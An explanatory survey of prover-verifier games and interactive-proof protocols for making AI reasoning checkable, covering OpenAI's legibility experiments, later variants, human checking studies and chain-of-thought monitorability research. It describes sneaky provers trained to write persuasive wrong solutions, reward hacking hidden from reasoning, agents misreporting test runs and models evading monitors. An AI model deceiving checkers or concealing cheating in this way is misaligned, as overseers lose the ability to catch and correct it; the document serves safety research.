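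But Kirchner and colleagues assume the zero loss without proof. As with the earlier theorems, it follows if the verifier could be a perfect classifier. Such a classifier exists mathematically, because each problem has one right answer and a function could compare the solution's final answer with it. That function would need to contain every answer in advance, and it would not use the solution's reasoning. The verifier in the experiments is deliberately weak so that it has to rely on what the prover writes.

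Without a zero-loss verifier, the second half of the proof fails. Suppose a problem has one correct and one wrong solution, and the verifier can't distinguish them. It has to give both the same score, and the best score under log loss is ½. The helpful prover submits the correct solution and the sneaky prover submits the wrong one. This is an equilibrium, but the verifier doesn't fully accept the correct solution or fully reject the wrong one.

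The experiments depart from the theorem in other ways, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. Language models sample their outputs at random and can't represent every function from problems to solutions, and alternating training may not find an equilibrium. The researchers therefore settled for measurable approximations: a helpful prover that is usually right, and a verifier that accepts most of that prover's correct solutions and few of the wrong ones that a limited search can find. They also required soundness only against provers of the same family as the helpful one, arguing that users need to trust only the kind of model they ask for answers.

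### How the errors change

Within each round, both provers learned to score higher with the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy rose for most of the round and then fell towards the end, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more updates to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The shared weights might also explain this, but separately trained attackers tended to need more updates in later rounds too.

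The wrong solutions changed as well. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In round 3, it multiplied 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age and then 15 by 5 to get her father's, which made him 75. Both round 3 multiplications are correct, but the first should have been 3 by 3, so anyone who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

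Another solution from round 3 concerns two flatmates who share the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. The sneaky prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounded up to four gallons and correctly calculated a share of $100 from that number. Some late errors were easier to spot. In a third solution from the same round, the prover assigned 11 days to November and then subtracted 11 from 28 to get 14 instead of 17.

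Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The average rating of the sneaky solutions rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion remained very low. The solutions still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could detect, but more of the surrounding text was sound. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as flawed, human checkers under a time limit were less accurate on the later sneaky solutions.

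### How small the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifier's size by its pretraining compute as a fraction of the prover's. Training followed the same pattern for verifiers with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's compute. The sneaky prover found errors that fooled the verifier early on but had more trouble in later rounds, while the helpful prover improved.

With the verifier at 1/10,000, training became unstable, and the provers performed poorly and wrote solutions that were hard to read. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with repeated promises to introduce some useful notations and concepts, then computed 3 × 5 = 190 and gave the answer as $385. The prover had learned to write solutions that scored well with a verifier that could barely process the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a model this limited may be unable to verify solutions.

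When the verifier was the same size as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round. The provers solved problems well but wrote solutions that people found hard to check. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to it. A verifier of this size may also be able to work out the answer itself and compare it with the prover's. It would then rely little on readable steps, and its scores would do little to encourage the prover to write them.

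These results don't establish a safe range of verifier sizes. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the 1/1,000 verifier and used the same settings for the others, so better settings might make the very small and very large ones work. The workable range probably also depends on the task, since a verifier that can follow primary-school arithmetic may be useless for checking an algebra proof.

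### When the roles develop separate styles

CGC is closer to the theory than SRC but worked less well. With CGC, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers and only slowly learned to make them convincing. The number of updates it needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5 onwards. If the verifier had been getting steadily more robust, the number should have risen throughout.

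Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles developed different writing styles. The verifier's training labels mark correctness, but most correct solutions come from the helpful role and most incorrect ones from the sneaky role. Suppose the helpful prover is right 90% of the time and the sneaky prover 5%. On an equal mix of solutions, a verifier that accepted everything in the helpful style and rejected everything in the sneaky style would be right about 92% of the time without checking any calculations. In the next round, a sneaky prover could fool it by copying the helpful style.

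To test whether the helpful and sneaky roles had separate styles, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. They measured its success by the probability that it would rank a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. With SRC, this probability came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With CGC, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

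This fits the difference between the two reward schemes. SRC rewards the sneaky prover only for errors that the verifier rates above the batch average, which pulls its writing towards what the verifier already accepts. CGC rewards it first for making any error. The evidence is still correlational, because Kirchner and colleagues didn't vary style alone. They also say that CGC might have done better with other settings or more rounds.

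The same weakness would affect any version of the game in which the prover's role almost always predicts whether its solution is correct, so anyone who reimplements the game should run this kind of check as well as measuring the verifier's accuracy.

### Where the labels come from

The algorithm uses ground-truth labels to balance the verifier's data, to decide which solution in a pair should score higher, and to set the sign of the prover's reward. A wrong label reverses both the ranking of the pair and the sign of the reward. Some synthetic problems probably had wrong answers, but in a preliminary comparison, verifiers trained on synthetic problems did not differ significantly in test accuracy from those trained on original problems.

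A more basic limitation is that the labels cover only final answers, so training teaches the verifier to rank solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning above solutions with wrong answers. The sneaky prover also gets no reward for producing flawed solutions with right answers. The game can therefore make a verifier more robust to convincing solutions with wrong answers while leaving it easily misled by flawed reasoning that ends in a right answer.

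Anyone who has labels for every problem could also train a model directly for correct answers, without a verifier. The game is useful if the habits the prover learns carry over to problems without labels, where a person or a weaker model has to judge the solution. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained on a single dataset. They hope that training on many subjects with known answers would generalise to subjects without them. They also suggest replacing some labels with other signals, such as whether several solutions agree, but a prover might learn to produce solutions that agree and are wrong.

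The dataset was also easy, with fairly standardised solutions, so it is unclear whether the method works on problems that the prover often fails or that need solutions several pages long. The prover had already seen some of the dataset's training problems during light mathematical training before the game. This probably made little difference to the dynamics, which looked similar when the researchers started from a model without that training.

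### Reproductions and variants

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, two researchers at KAIST reproduced the game with small open models. Llama-2-7b-chat was the prover and Qwen2-1.5B the verifier, with 8,000 grade-school problems for each. The verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, a far smaller difference than in OpenAI's experiment. The researchers gave the sneaky prover the right answer so that it could avoid that answer without solving the problem. They also divided the centred scores by their standard deviation, because training was otherwise too slow. Other changes included a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and a cross-entropy loss for the verifier.

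The helpful prover's accuracy again fell after a certain number of updates within a round. In round 4, the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores even after eight passes through the data, and the researchers stopped there. These results, obtained on the same kind of problem but without access to GPT-4 models, support the general pattern that Kirchner and colleagues reported. The researchers didn't test whether people find the solutions easier to check.

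The researchers then trained their own variant of the game, which has a separate solver and translator. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it has to argue for a wrong one. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that scores above average earns a negative reward, and the penalty grows with the score. This discourages persuasive accounts of wrong answers, but it departs from the paper's theorem, in which a faithful translator always gains from a higher score.

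In one of the sneaky translations, every step is true, but the answer is wrong because the final addition is missing. The problem says that readers borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total, which is 168. The translator calculated that readers borrowed 126 books today and gave 126 as the answer.

Several later projects keep the sneaky role but use it mainly to train a better verifier. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to play against each other over single steps. One copy, the sneaky generator, turns a correct step into an incorrect one. The other, the critic, writes an analysis of the step and judges it. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1. To check that an altered step was really wrong, the researchers had another language model finish the solution several times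 from each version of the step. They kept the pair only if solutions continued from the original step succeeded at least 75% of the time and those continued from the altered step never did.

This removes the need for experts to mark new steps, but it still requires a way to recognise a successful solution. Human marks from an earlier dataset also helped to prepare both models for the game. The test judges a step only by its effect on the model, so a confusing but correct step might count as an error, and the procedure discards a false step if the model sometimes recovers from it. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7% after two rounds.

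Chen and colleagues also found that training worked better when the players were evenly matched. Their sneaky generator started out weaker than the critic and fell further behind after the first update, so they pitted the updated generator against the original critic. The critic's gain on ProcessBench is compatible with the failure of equal-sized models in the OpenAI experiments. ProcessBench measures how well a critic finds other models' errors, and a critic can improve at that without becoming harder for its own opponent to fool.

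*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses two 8-billion-parameter models in a similar game. The generator alters steps from reference solutions. It earns 1 for an error that the verifier accepts, 0 for an error that the verifier catches and −1 if the step is still correct. A program decides whether the step is correct by comparing its wording, numbers, nouns and order of operations with the reference. This check takes little compute, but it could mistake an unusual valid step for an error. Half of the steps used to train the verifier come from the reference solutions, and the other half come from current and past generators. Past generators are included so that the verifier still catches old errors.

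The researchers report that their verifier improved the accuracy of the models it guided by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing verifier. The published averages call for some caution, because the new verifier's reported average lead over its main competitor for Gemma-3-27B is 12.6 points, but its lead is no more than 6.4 points on any of the five benchmarks. A plain average over all four models and five benchmarks gives a lead of about 2.3 points over that competitor.

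Other variants change how the errors arise. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) describes a model that writes hidden errors and a second model that diagnoses them, given the reference answer. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) replaces the trained adversary with noise in the evidence the models receive. Adding noise takes less compute than training an adversary, but the noise doesn't adapt to the verifier's weaknesses as a sneaky prover does.

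In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), a strong "senior" model and a weak "junior" model randomly take turns writing the same solution, and the senior is rewarded only if the joint solution succeeds. The senior therefore has to write steps that the junior can continue. This method has no sneaky role or verifier's score. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines whether it can preserve the gains of ordinary training for correct answers. That paper measures legibility by how well the junior can predict the senior's reasoning, whereas Kirchner and colleagues measured how well a reader can judge whether a solution is correct. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that definitions of legibility vary between papers, and that text can be coherent line by line while leaving out reasoning that only a strong model can supply.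 Tandem training penalises such gaps when they cause the junior to fail, but it does not estimate how often the junior would accept a wrong solution that another model had written to fool it.

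## Whether people can check the solutions, and what it costs in accuracy

The small verifier is a proxy for a human reader, but people may not be able to follow a solution that it scores highly. Kirchner and colleagues therefore asked contractors to judge solutions from provers at different stages of training. They measured legibility by how accurately and quickly the contractors could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

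### Forty-five seconds a solution

The solutions came from the starting prover, a prover trained only for correct answers, and the helpful prover at the end of each round of the game. All the provers answered test problems from the grade-school dataset. For each prover and problem, the researchers took up to one correct and one incorrect solution. They left out problems that yielded only one kind. In each round, the 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect for about a third of the problems.

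The researchers assigned the solutions at random to 75 people. Each person got a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each prover, so guessing would be right about half the time. Each worked for at most four hours and was not told whether their judgments were right. The researchers excluded four people whose results they could not distinguish from guessing. They collected 15,983 judgments, a little over 200 per person.

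The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. They were told to judge the mathematics, to be lenient about language, and to guess if time ran out. They were also told that they might not have time to read everything. In one sample task, the problem is to find the weight of a container with five animals inside. The solution includes the odd claim that "the pink frog is a green toad", but it reaches the right total of 260 pounds. The question and solution together come to roughly 250 words, plus a long sum, so a contractor would have to read more than five words a second while checking the arithmetic to finish in 45 seconds.

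### Training for correct answers alone

The comparison prover had no verifier. A program rewarded it for a correct final answer, regardless of the steps before it. It became highly accurate on the grade-school problems, but its solutions grew longer because it started solving each question in several ways. Later in training, the text became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct. At around 8,000 updates, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

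Contractors judged solutions that this prover wrote after 3,000 and 7,000 updates, both before that drop. They had reliably told the starting prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained prover. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was greatest on questions the prover could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

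No part of the reward favoured obscure writing. Solving a problem twice may help a model settle on the right answer, but it gives the reader twice as much to check. Because the time limit was fixed, length alone could explain some of the decline, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of confusing prose.

The labels may also make the decline look larger than it was. Contractors judged the whole solution, but the program that labelled it checked only the final answer. A careful contractor would have disagreed with the label if they rejected a solution that reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, and this is more likely when the reasoning is muddled.

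### The helpful prover over the rounds

The helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent throughout the game. From round to round, it solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, it was considerably more accurate than the starting prover, but its solutions were no easier to check than the starting prover's, since the contractors did about as well with both. The starting prover had trained on mathematics written by people, and its solutions were already easy to judge.

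The contractors' accuracy rose even though the choice of problems probably made their task harder. As a prover improves, the problems it still sometimes gets wrong tend to be the more difficult ones, and people should find those harder to judge.

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people. But the incorrect solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes, which it had no incentive to make persuasive. The study therefore measures how well people catch ordinary errors but not how well they resist deception.

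### The pilot with sneaky solutions

The human data on deceptive solutions come from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order, from earliest to latest, over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

People labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. Fatigue could explain the fall, but practice can't, because it should have made people better at the later rounds. The result agrees with GPT-4's ratings, which suggested that the sneaky prover's errors became more localised, but it is much weaker evidence than the main study provides for the helpful prover.

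The human judgments of provers trained against a verifier of their own size also came from the pilot, so the finding that people struggled with those solutions has the same weakness.

A third set of solutions in the pilot came from a simpler kind of training, which Kirchner and colleagues call iterative Goodharting. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it. The prover had no assigned role, and its reward was the verifier's score whether its answer was right or wrong. Each new verifier then trained on the resulting correct and incorrect solutions. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. Making a verifier more robust may therefore not be enough to make solutions easier for people to judge. However, the pilot had only ten people, so it could easily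 have missed a moderate improvement.

### From school maths to harder work

The main study gives good evidence that a prover's training affects how well people can quickly judge its solutions to short school problems. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one measure of legibility. For code, a reader might instead need to trace what the program does, find a bug or summarise its purpose.

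The time limit makes capable readers less reliable by hurrying them. Most of the contractors could presumably have solved these problems themselves with a few more minutes. People would face a different difficulty with a model much more capable than they are, and the experiment doesn't reproduce it. Someone checking a research proof may have weeks to read it and still not know enough to recognise the false step. A clear layout helps a hurried reader find the line that matters, but it may do little for a reader who can't tell whether that line is true.

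Some judgments are also hard to put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain how they know whose it is. Training models to write better explanations would be of little use for such judgments.

### The size of the tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correct answers. This difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training a model to be checkable as well as correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only prover, a tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI says the game achieved half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. If both reports are right, the starting prover solved about 40% of the problems.

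Whether legibility is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often readers would otherwise misjudge solutions. Suppose people misjudge 10% of the solutions from the game and 20% of those from the correctness-only prover, whether the answers are right or wrong. Out of 100 solutions from the game, they would accept 54 of the 60 correct ones and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so 93% of the accepted answers would be right. Out of 100 from the correctness-only prover, they would accept 64 of the 80 correct ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so 94% would be right. With these invented error rates, the less legible prover gives people ten more correct answers and no more wrong ones.

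The comparison changes if people are especially bad at catching the correctness-only prover's wrong answers. This is plausible because most of those answers would come from hard questions, where the contractors' judgment declined most. If people accepted 40% of its wrong answers, only 89% of the answers they accepted would be right. Legibility would matter even more if a prover were trying to deceive its readers, or if nobody knew how accurate it was.

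The 20-point figure may also overstate the loss in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The prover in the game also had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so the verifier had to read any attempts the prover abandoned along the way.

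### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve the problem and a second to make its reasoning legible. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* bases its solver-translator game on this idea. The KAIST researchers first train the solver for correct answers and then fix its weights. They sample 16 of its solutions to each problem and give them to the translator, which translates them in its faithful and sneaky roles. The verifier trains on translations from every round so far, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before.

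Write s(x) for the solver's solution to problem x, τ(s(x)) for the faithful translation, and v for the verifier's score. The game aims for three properties:

- Faithfulness: τ(s(x)) has the same final answer as s(x).
- Completeness: if the answer in τ(s(x)) is correct, then v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1.
- Soundness: if any solution z has an incorrect answer, then v(x, z) = 0.

Completeness no longer requires the system to solve every problem. If a solver gets 57 out of 100 problems right, the system can meet all three conditions if the verifier accepts the 57 correct translations and rejects the other 43. The new definition is better suited to models that make mistakes, but it doesn't measure ability. A solver that was always wrong would satisfy completeness automatically, so anyone using the definition has to report accuracy separately.

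The KAIST researchers tested accuracy on 1,024 problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator (decoupled game) | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is one problem out of 1,024. A difference this small follows almost directly from faithfulness, since a translator that keeps the solver's answers also keeps its accuracy. In a separate measurement, the translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time. The table therefore confirms that the translator rarely changes an answer, but it doesn't show that people, or even the verifier, find the translations easier to check.

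The researchers didn't test whether people can check the solutions, and their sample translations give some reason to doubt it. In the problem about the library books, the trained solver added yesterday's 42 to today's 126 and correctly answered 168. Before the game, the faithful translation was wordy but included the addition. By round 8 it was much shorter and gave only the two daily figures and the answer, 168. The sneaky translation from the same round gave the same two figures and the answer 126. A reader can tell which is right only by doing the missing addition. A translation can omit this step and still count as faithful, because faithfulness compares only final answers.

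The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. In the decoupled system, the solver could write up to 2,048 tokens of working before the translator began, whereas the prover in the ordinary game had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. The researchers acknowledge that this may be another main cause of the 22.3% result. The ordinary game also ran for only four rounds, compared with eight for the decoupled game. A fairer baseline would let a single prover reason first and then submit only its write-up to the verifier.

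The models were small and old by 2026 standards. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which solved fewer than one problem in ten before training. The loss of accuracy could be quite different for a model that already solves most school maths problems. A preliminary test with an even smaller verifier also showed little improvement in legibility.

### Training pressure on the chain of thought

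In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the verifier scores the prover's chain of thought. They warn that, apart from any loss of accuracy, training this text could worsen deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real intentions. For example, a coding model might write in its reasoning that it will pass the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad to a grader, the model can improve its reward either by no longer cheating or by continuing to cheat without mentioning it, which removes the evidence from its reasoning.

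Developers now depend on that evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that intends to cheat but doesn't say so. TNW (2026) reports that around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere published a position paper in July 2025 that called monitorability a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

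Kirchner and colleagues propose addressing this danger by training only the final write-up. The model can reason in any way, and the verifier scores a separate explanation written afterwards. The decoupled game works this way, because the solver's reward depends only on its answer and the verifier reads only the translation.

OpenAI has since recommended a similar separation for training in general. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. A prover-verifier game could follow this guideline if the verifier saw only the write-up.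 The guidelines cover training rather than deployment, and OpenAI describes them as best practices that it expects to revise. They are not evidence that every training run follows them.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes a direct incentive to disguise it, but the reasoning can still become unreadable. In the correctness-only experiment, the grading program checked only the final answer, and the text leading up to that answer became unintelligible. Training on the write-up could also affect the reasoning indirectly if the same weights produce both. Using a separate model to translate the reasoning into the write-up avoids this, but running two models takes more computing power.

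A write-up also can't replace the chain of thought for every purpose. A valid proof establishes its conclusion however the prover found it, so Kirchner and colleagues' definition of legibility doesn't require a solution to describe how the prover reasoned. But a coding agent can clearly report that it ran all the tests when it didn't. Someone investigating the agent's conduct needs a record of its actions, and its unpolished reasoning may help too.

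The evidence on how ordinary reinforcement learning affects chain-of-thought reasoning is mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that training at the frontier scales of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. It also describes a "monitorability tax" on users. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one run at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation.

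A study from March 2026 tested whether models can control their reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while thinking. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, with most below 10%. When the instructions applied to the final output instead, the same models succeeded 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced control over the reasoning more than tenfold. These results favour grading the write-up, since models can already adapt it to instructions but have much more difficulty disguising their reasoning.

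Later findings are less reassuring. TNW reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) presented an OpenAI team's findings that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps. The team calls these measures imperfect proxies but expects models to get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

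The March and November findings on reinforcement learning conflict, so its effect may depend on the model and the kind of training. Both concern reinforcement learning in general, so they don't show how much a prover-verifier game would add. An experiment could test that directly by training the same prover twice, once with a verifier that reads its reasoning and once with a verifier that reads only the write-up, and measuring how often a monitor catches each version cheating.

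## Protocols with several rounds or several provers

In the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. A verifier that can also ask questions can check many more kinds of claim, as long as the prover can't predict the questions.

The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can send the relabelling and let the verifier check that the lines match. Nobody knows a form of short proof that works for every pair of graphs that are not isomorphic. Such a proof would have to rule out every relabelling, and a graph with 20 points has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

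With questions, the verifier can test the claim that two graphs differ:

1. It tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs and keeps the result secret.
2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. It asks which graph it started from.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points, each joined to two others. The prover can identify the shuffled graph every time by checking whether it is in one piece. If both graphs were hexagons with different labels, the verifier would send a randomly labelled hexagon whatever the result of the coin toss, and the prover could only guess. As in the earlier test for non-squares, a prover that falsely claims the graphs differ in structure passes all k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ.

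The secret coin is essential. *iSMC* (2026), a paper on a tool for verifying models of computer systems, notes that interaction adds power only when the verifier makes random choices. If the verifier followed a fixed rule, the prover could work out every question in advance and send the whole conversation as one message, an ordinary NP certificate. With random questions, interactive proofs can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, credits this result to Shamir in 1992. A language-model verifier that always asked the same questions would lose much of the benefit, because training could teach the prover a stock reply to each.

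### Who can talk to whom

Hammond and Adam-Day describe all such protocols in one framework. A protocol specifies the players, the channels between them and who may speak in each channel at each turn. Players see only the messages in their own channels, and one verifier ends the game by accepting or rejecting. The framework also sets four conditions: the verifier does best by giving the right answer, it cannot solve the problem alone, any prover can solve it, and the provers' aims conflict with the verifier's in at least some cases.

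| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems it can verify in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-message game | One | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | One helpful, one unhelpful | One message from either, chosen at random | MA |
| Debate | Two opponents | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | Two, kept apart | Several rounds | NEXP |

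MA is like NP, except that the verifier may use randomness when it checks the certificate. In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, the message is a feature of the input, and the verifier either names the input's class or answers "not sure". The message doesn't identify which prover sent it. The verifier receives no penalty for answering "not sure" when the sender was unhelpful, so it can give that answer when the evidence is weak.

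NEXP includes problems whose certificates may be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. With two provers, the verifier can still check such problems by comparing their answers. A single prover can adjust each answer to fit its earlier ones, but a prover that can't see the other conversation doesn't know which answers it has to match. Soundness holds even if the provers agree on a strategy and share random numbers beforehand, so two copies of the same language model would qualify if neither could see the other's messages.

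The table describes ideal players. The provers have unlimited computing power, and the verifier can run any polynomial-time algorithm. The NP entry also requires that the verifier never accept a false claim, the restriction that Proposition 7 exposed. No trained prover has unlimited power, and trained networks may fail to find a protocol that exists in principle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies a more realistic case, doubly-efficient proofs, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier runs in close to linear time. The verifier may also consult an oracle, an outside source of answers such as a person's judgment, but the number of queries must grow more slowly than the input. Soundness still has to hold against dishonest provers with unlimited power. If it holds only against polynomial-time provers, complexity theorists call the system an argument rather than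 a proof.

Hammond and Adam-Day also designed zero-knowledge versions, in which the verifier learns the answer and nothing else. They add a second verifier trained to extract information and a simulator trained to produce the same conversation without access to the prover. Training penalises the prover when the simulator fails, because a conversation that a weak model can imitate reveals nothing more. A company might use this to stop customers from copying its model by using the model's answers.

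### Matching graphs and finding bugs

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 vertices each. Half of the pairs were isomorphic. The players were small neural networks that exchanged vertices of the graphs as messages. The prover's graph network had five layers and the verifier's had two, which limited the differences between graphs that the verifier could detect alone.

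With one prover and several rounds, the verifier learned to classify the pairs of graphs almost perfectly. The one-message game, debate and the two-prover protocol brought no improvement. The researchers attribute this mainly to the task, which a verifier that can question one prover can solve easily by picking a random point in one graph and asking for the matching point in the other. The verifier can't ask anything in the one-message game, and the method is harder to learn with two provers. Interaction helped most for verifiers that could not solve the task alone.

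The learned method is weaker than the coin test. Every point has two neighbours in both a hexagon and a pair of triangles, so a verifier that compares only points' immediate surroundings would accept any match the prover offered. The method worked on randomly generated graphs because most of them have points that are easy to tell apart.

The second experiment was closer to practical use. It used 4,877 programming problems with correct human-written solutions, and GPT-4o-mini added a subtle bug to a copy of each. The median bug changed only seven characters, and every buggy program failed at least one test. GPT-4o served as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. In the single-prover protocol, the prover had to argue for accepting the code whether or not it was correct, while the verifier asked questions and then decided. Over eight rounds of training, the researchers fine-tuned each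 model on the conversations that earned it a reward.

Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The multi-round protocols with one or two provers gained the most, around 11%. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time, as a rough measure of worst-case error. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the two-prover protocol did best.

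Part of the 11% may be due to a poorly trained baseline. The lone verifier initially rejected too much code, and training made this worse because it kept only the conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly, most of which were rejections. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's decisions with the right answers during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little, so the advantage of interaction must have shrunk. Worst-case performance improved for every protocol, especially for debate.

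In a debate, two provers argue for opposing answers and the verifier picks a side. Each prover is meant to expose the other's errors, but one may have a harder job. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that the prover arguing against a program needs to find only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line, and they suggest that this made the verifier reject too often. In other experiments, which they and later researchers review, judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. However, debate between untrained models had only a limited benefit over a judge working alone.

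### A fixed verifier and a trained prover

In all these experiments, the evidence for soundness is that the trained provers rarely fooled the verifier. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum avoided relying on this evidence with self-proving models. For a particular task, they fix a verification algorithm that they can prove is sound, and they train only the prover.

For example, suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, with the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The proof is valid however the model found the two numbers.

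Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, explain that soundness here holds against every prover, while researchers measure how often the model proves its answers as an average over typical inputs. If a model proves 95% of its answers, users can rely on those answers, apart from any small error the algorithm allows. The other 5% come back without a proof. More training may raise the 95%, but it can't weaken soundness because the verifier doesn't change. A learned verifier doesn't guarantee soundness against a new prover.

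The drawback is that someone has to devise a proof system for each task. Hammond and Adam-Day chose learned verifiers because they expect this approach to scale better to real problems. No known algorithm can decide whether an argument in English is valid, or whether a program matches an informal description of what it should do.

### Accept, reject or challenge

Prompting two existing models to play the roles avoids the computation needed to train them. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used this approach in *Trust but Verify* to decide when a system should answer or abstain. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately, plus a short explanation. The verifier sees this material but not the prover's chain of thought. It can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the least convincing claim. After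 a challenge, the prover can strengthen its defence or change its answer, and the exchange continues for up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions:

| Prover and verifier | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy on the rest | Model calls per question |
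|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | About 3 |
| The same, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | About 6 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | About 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | About 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% | About 29 |

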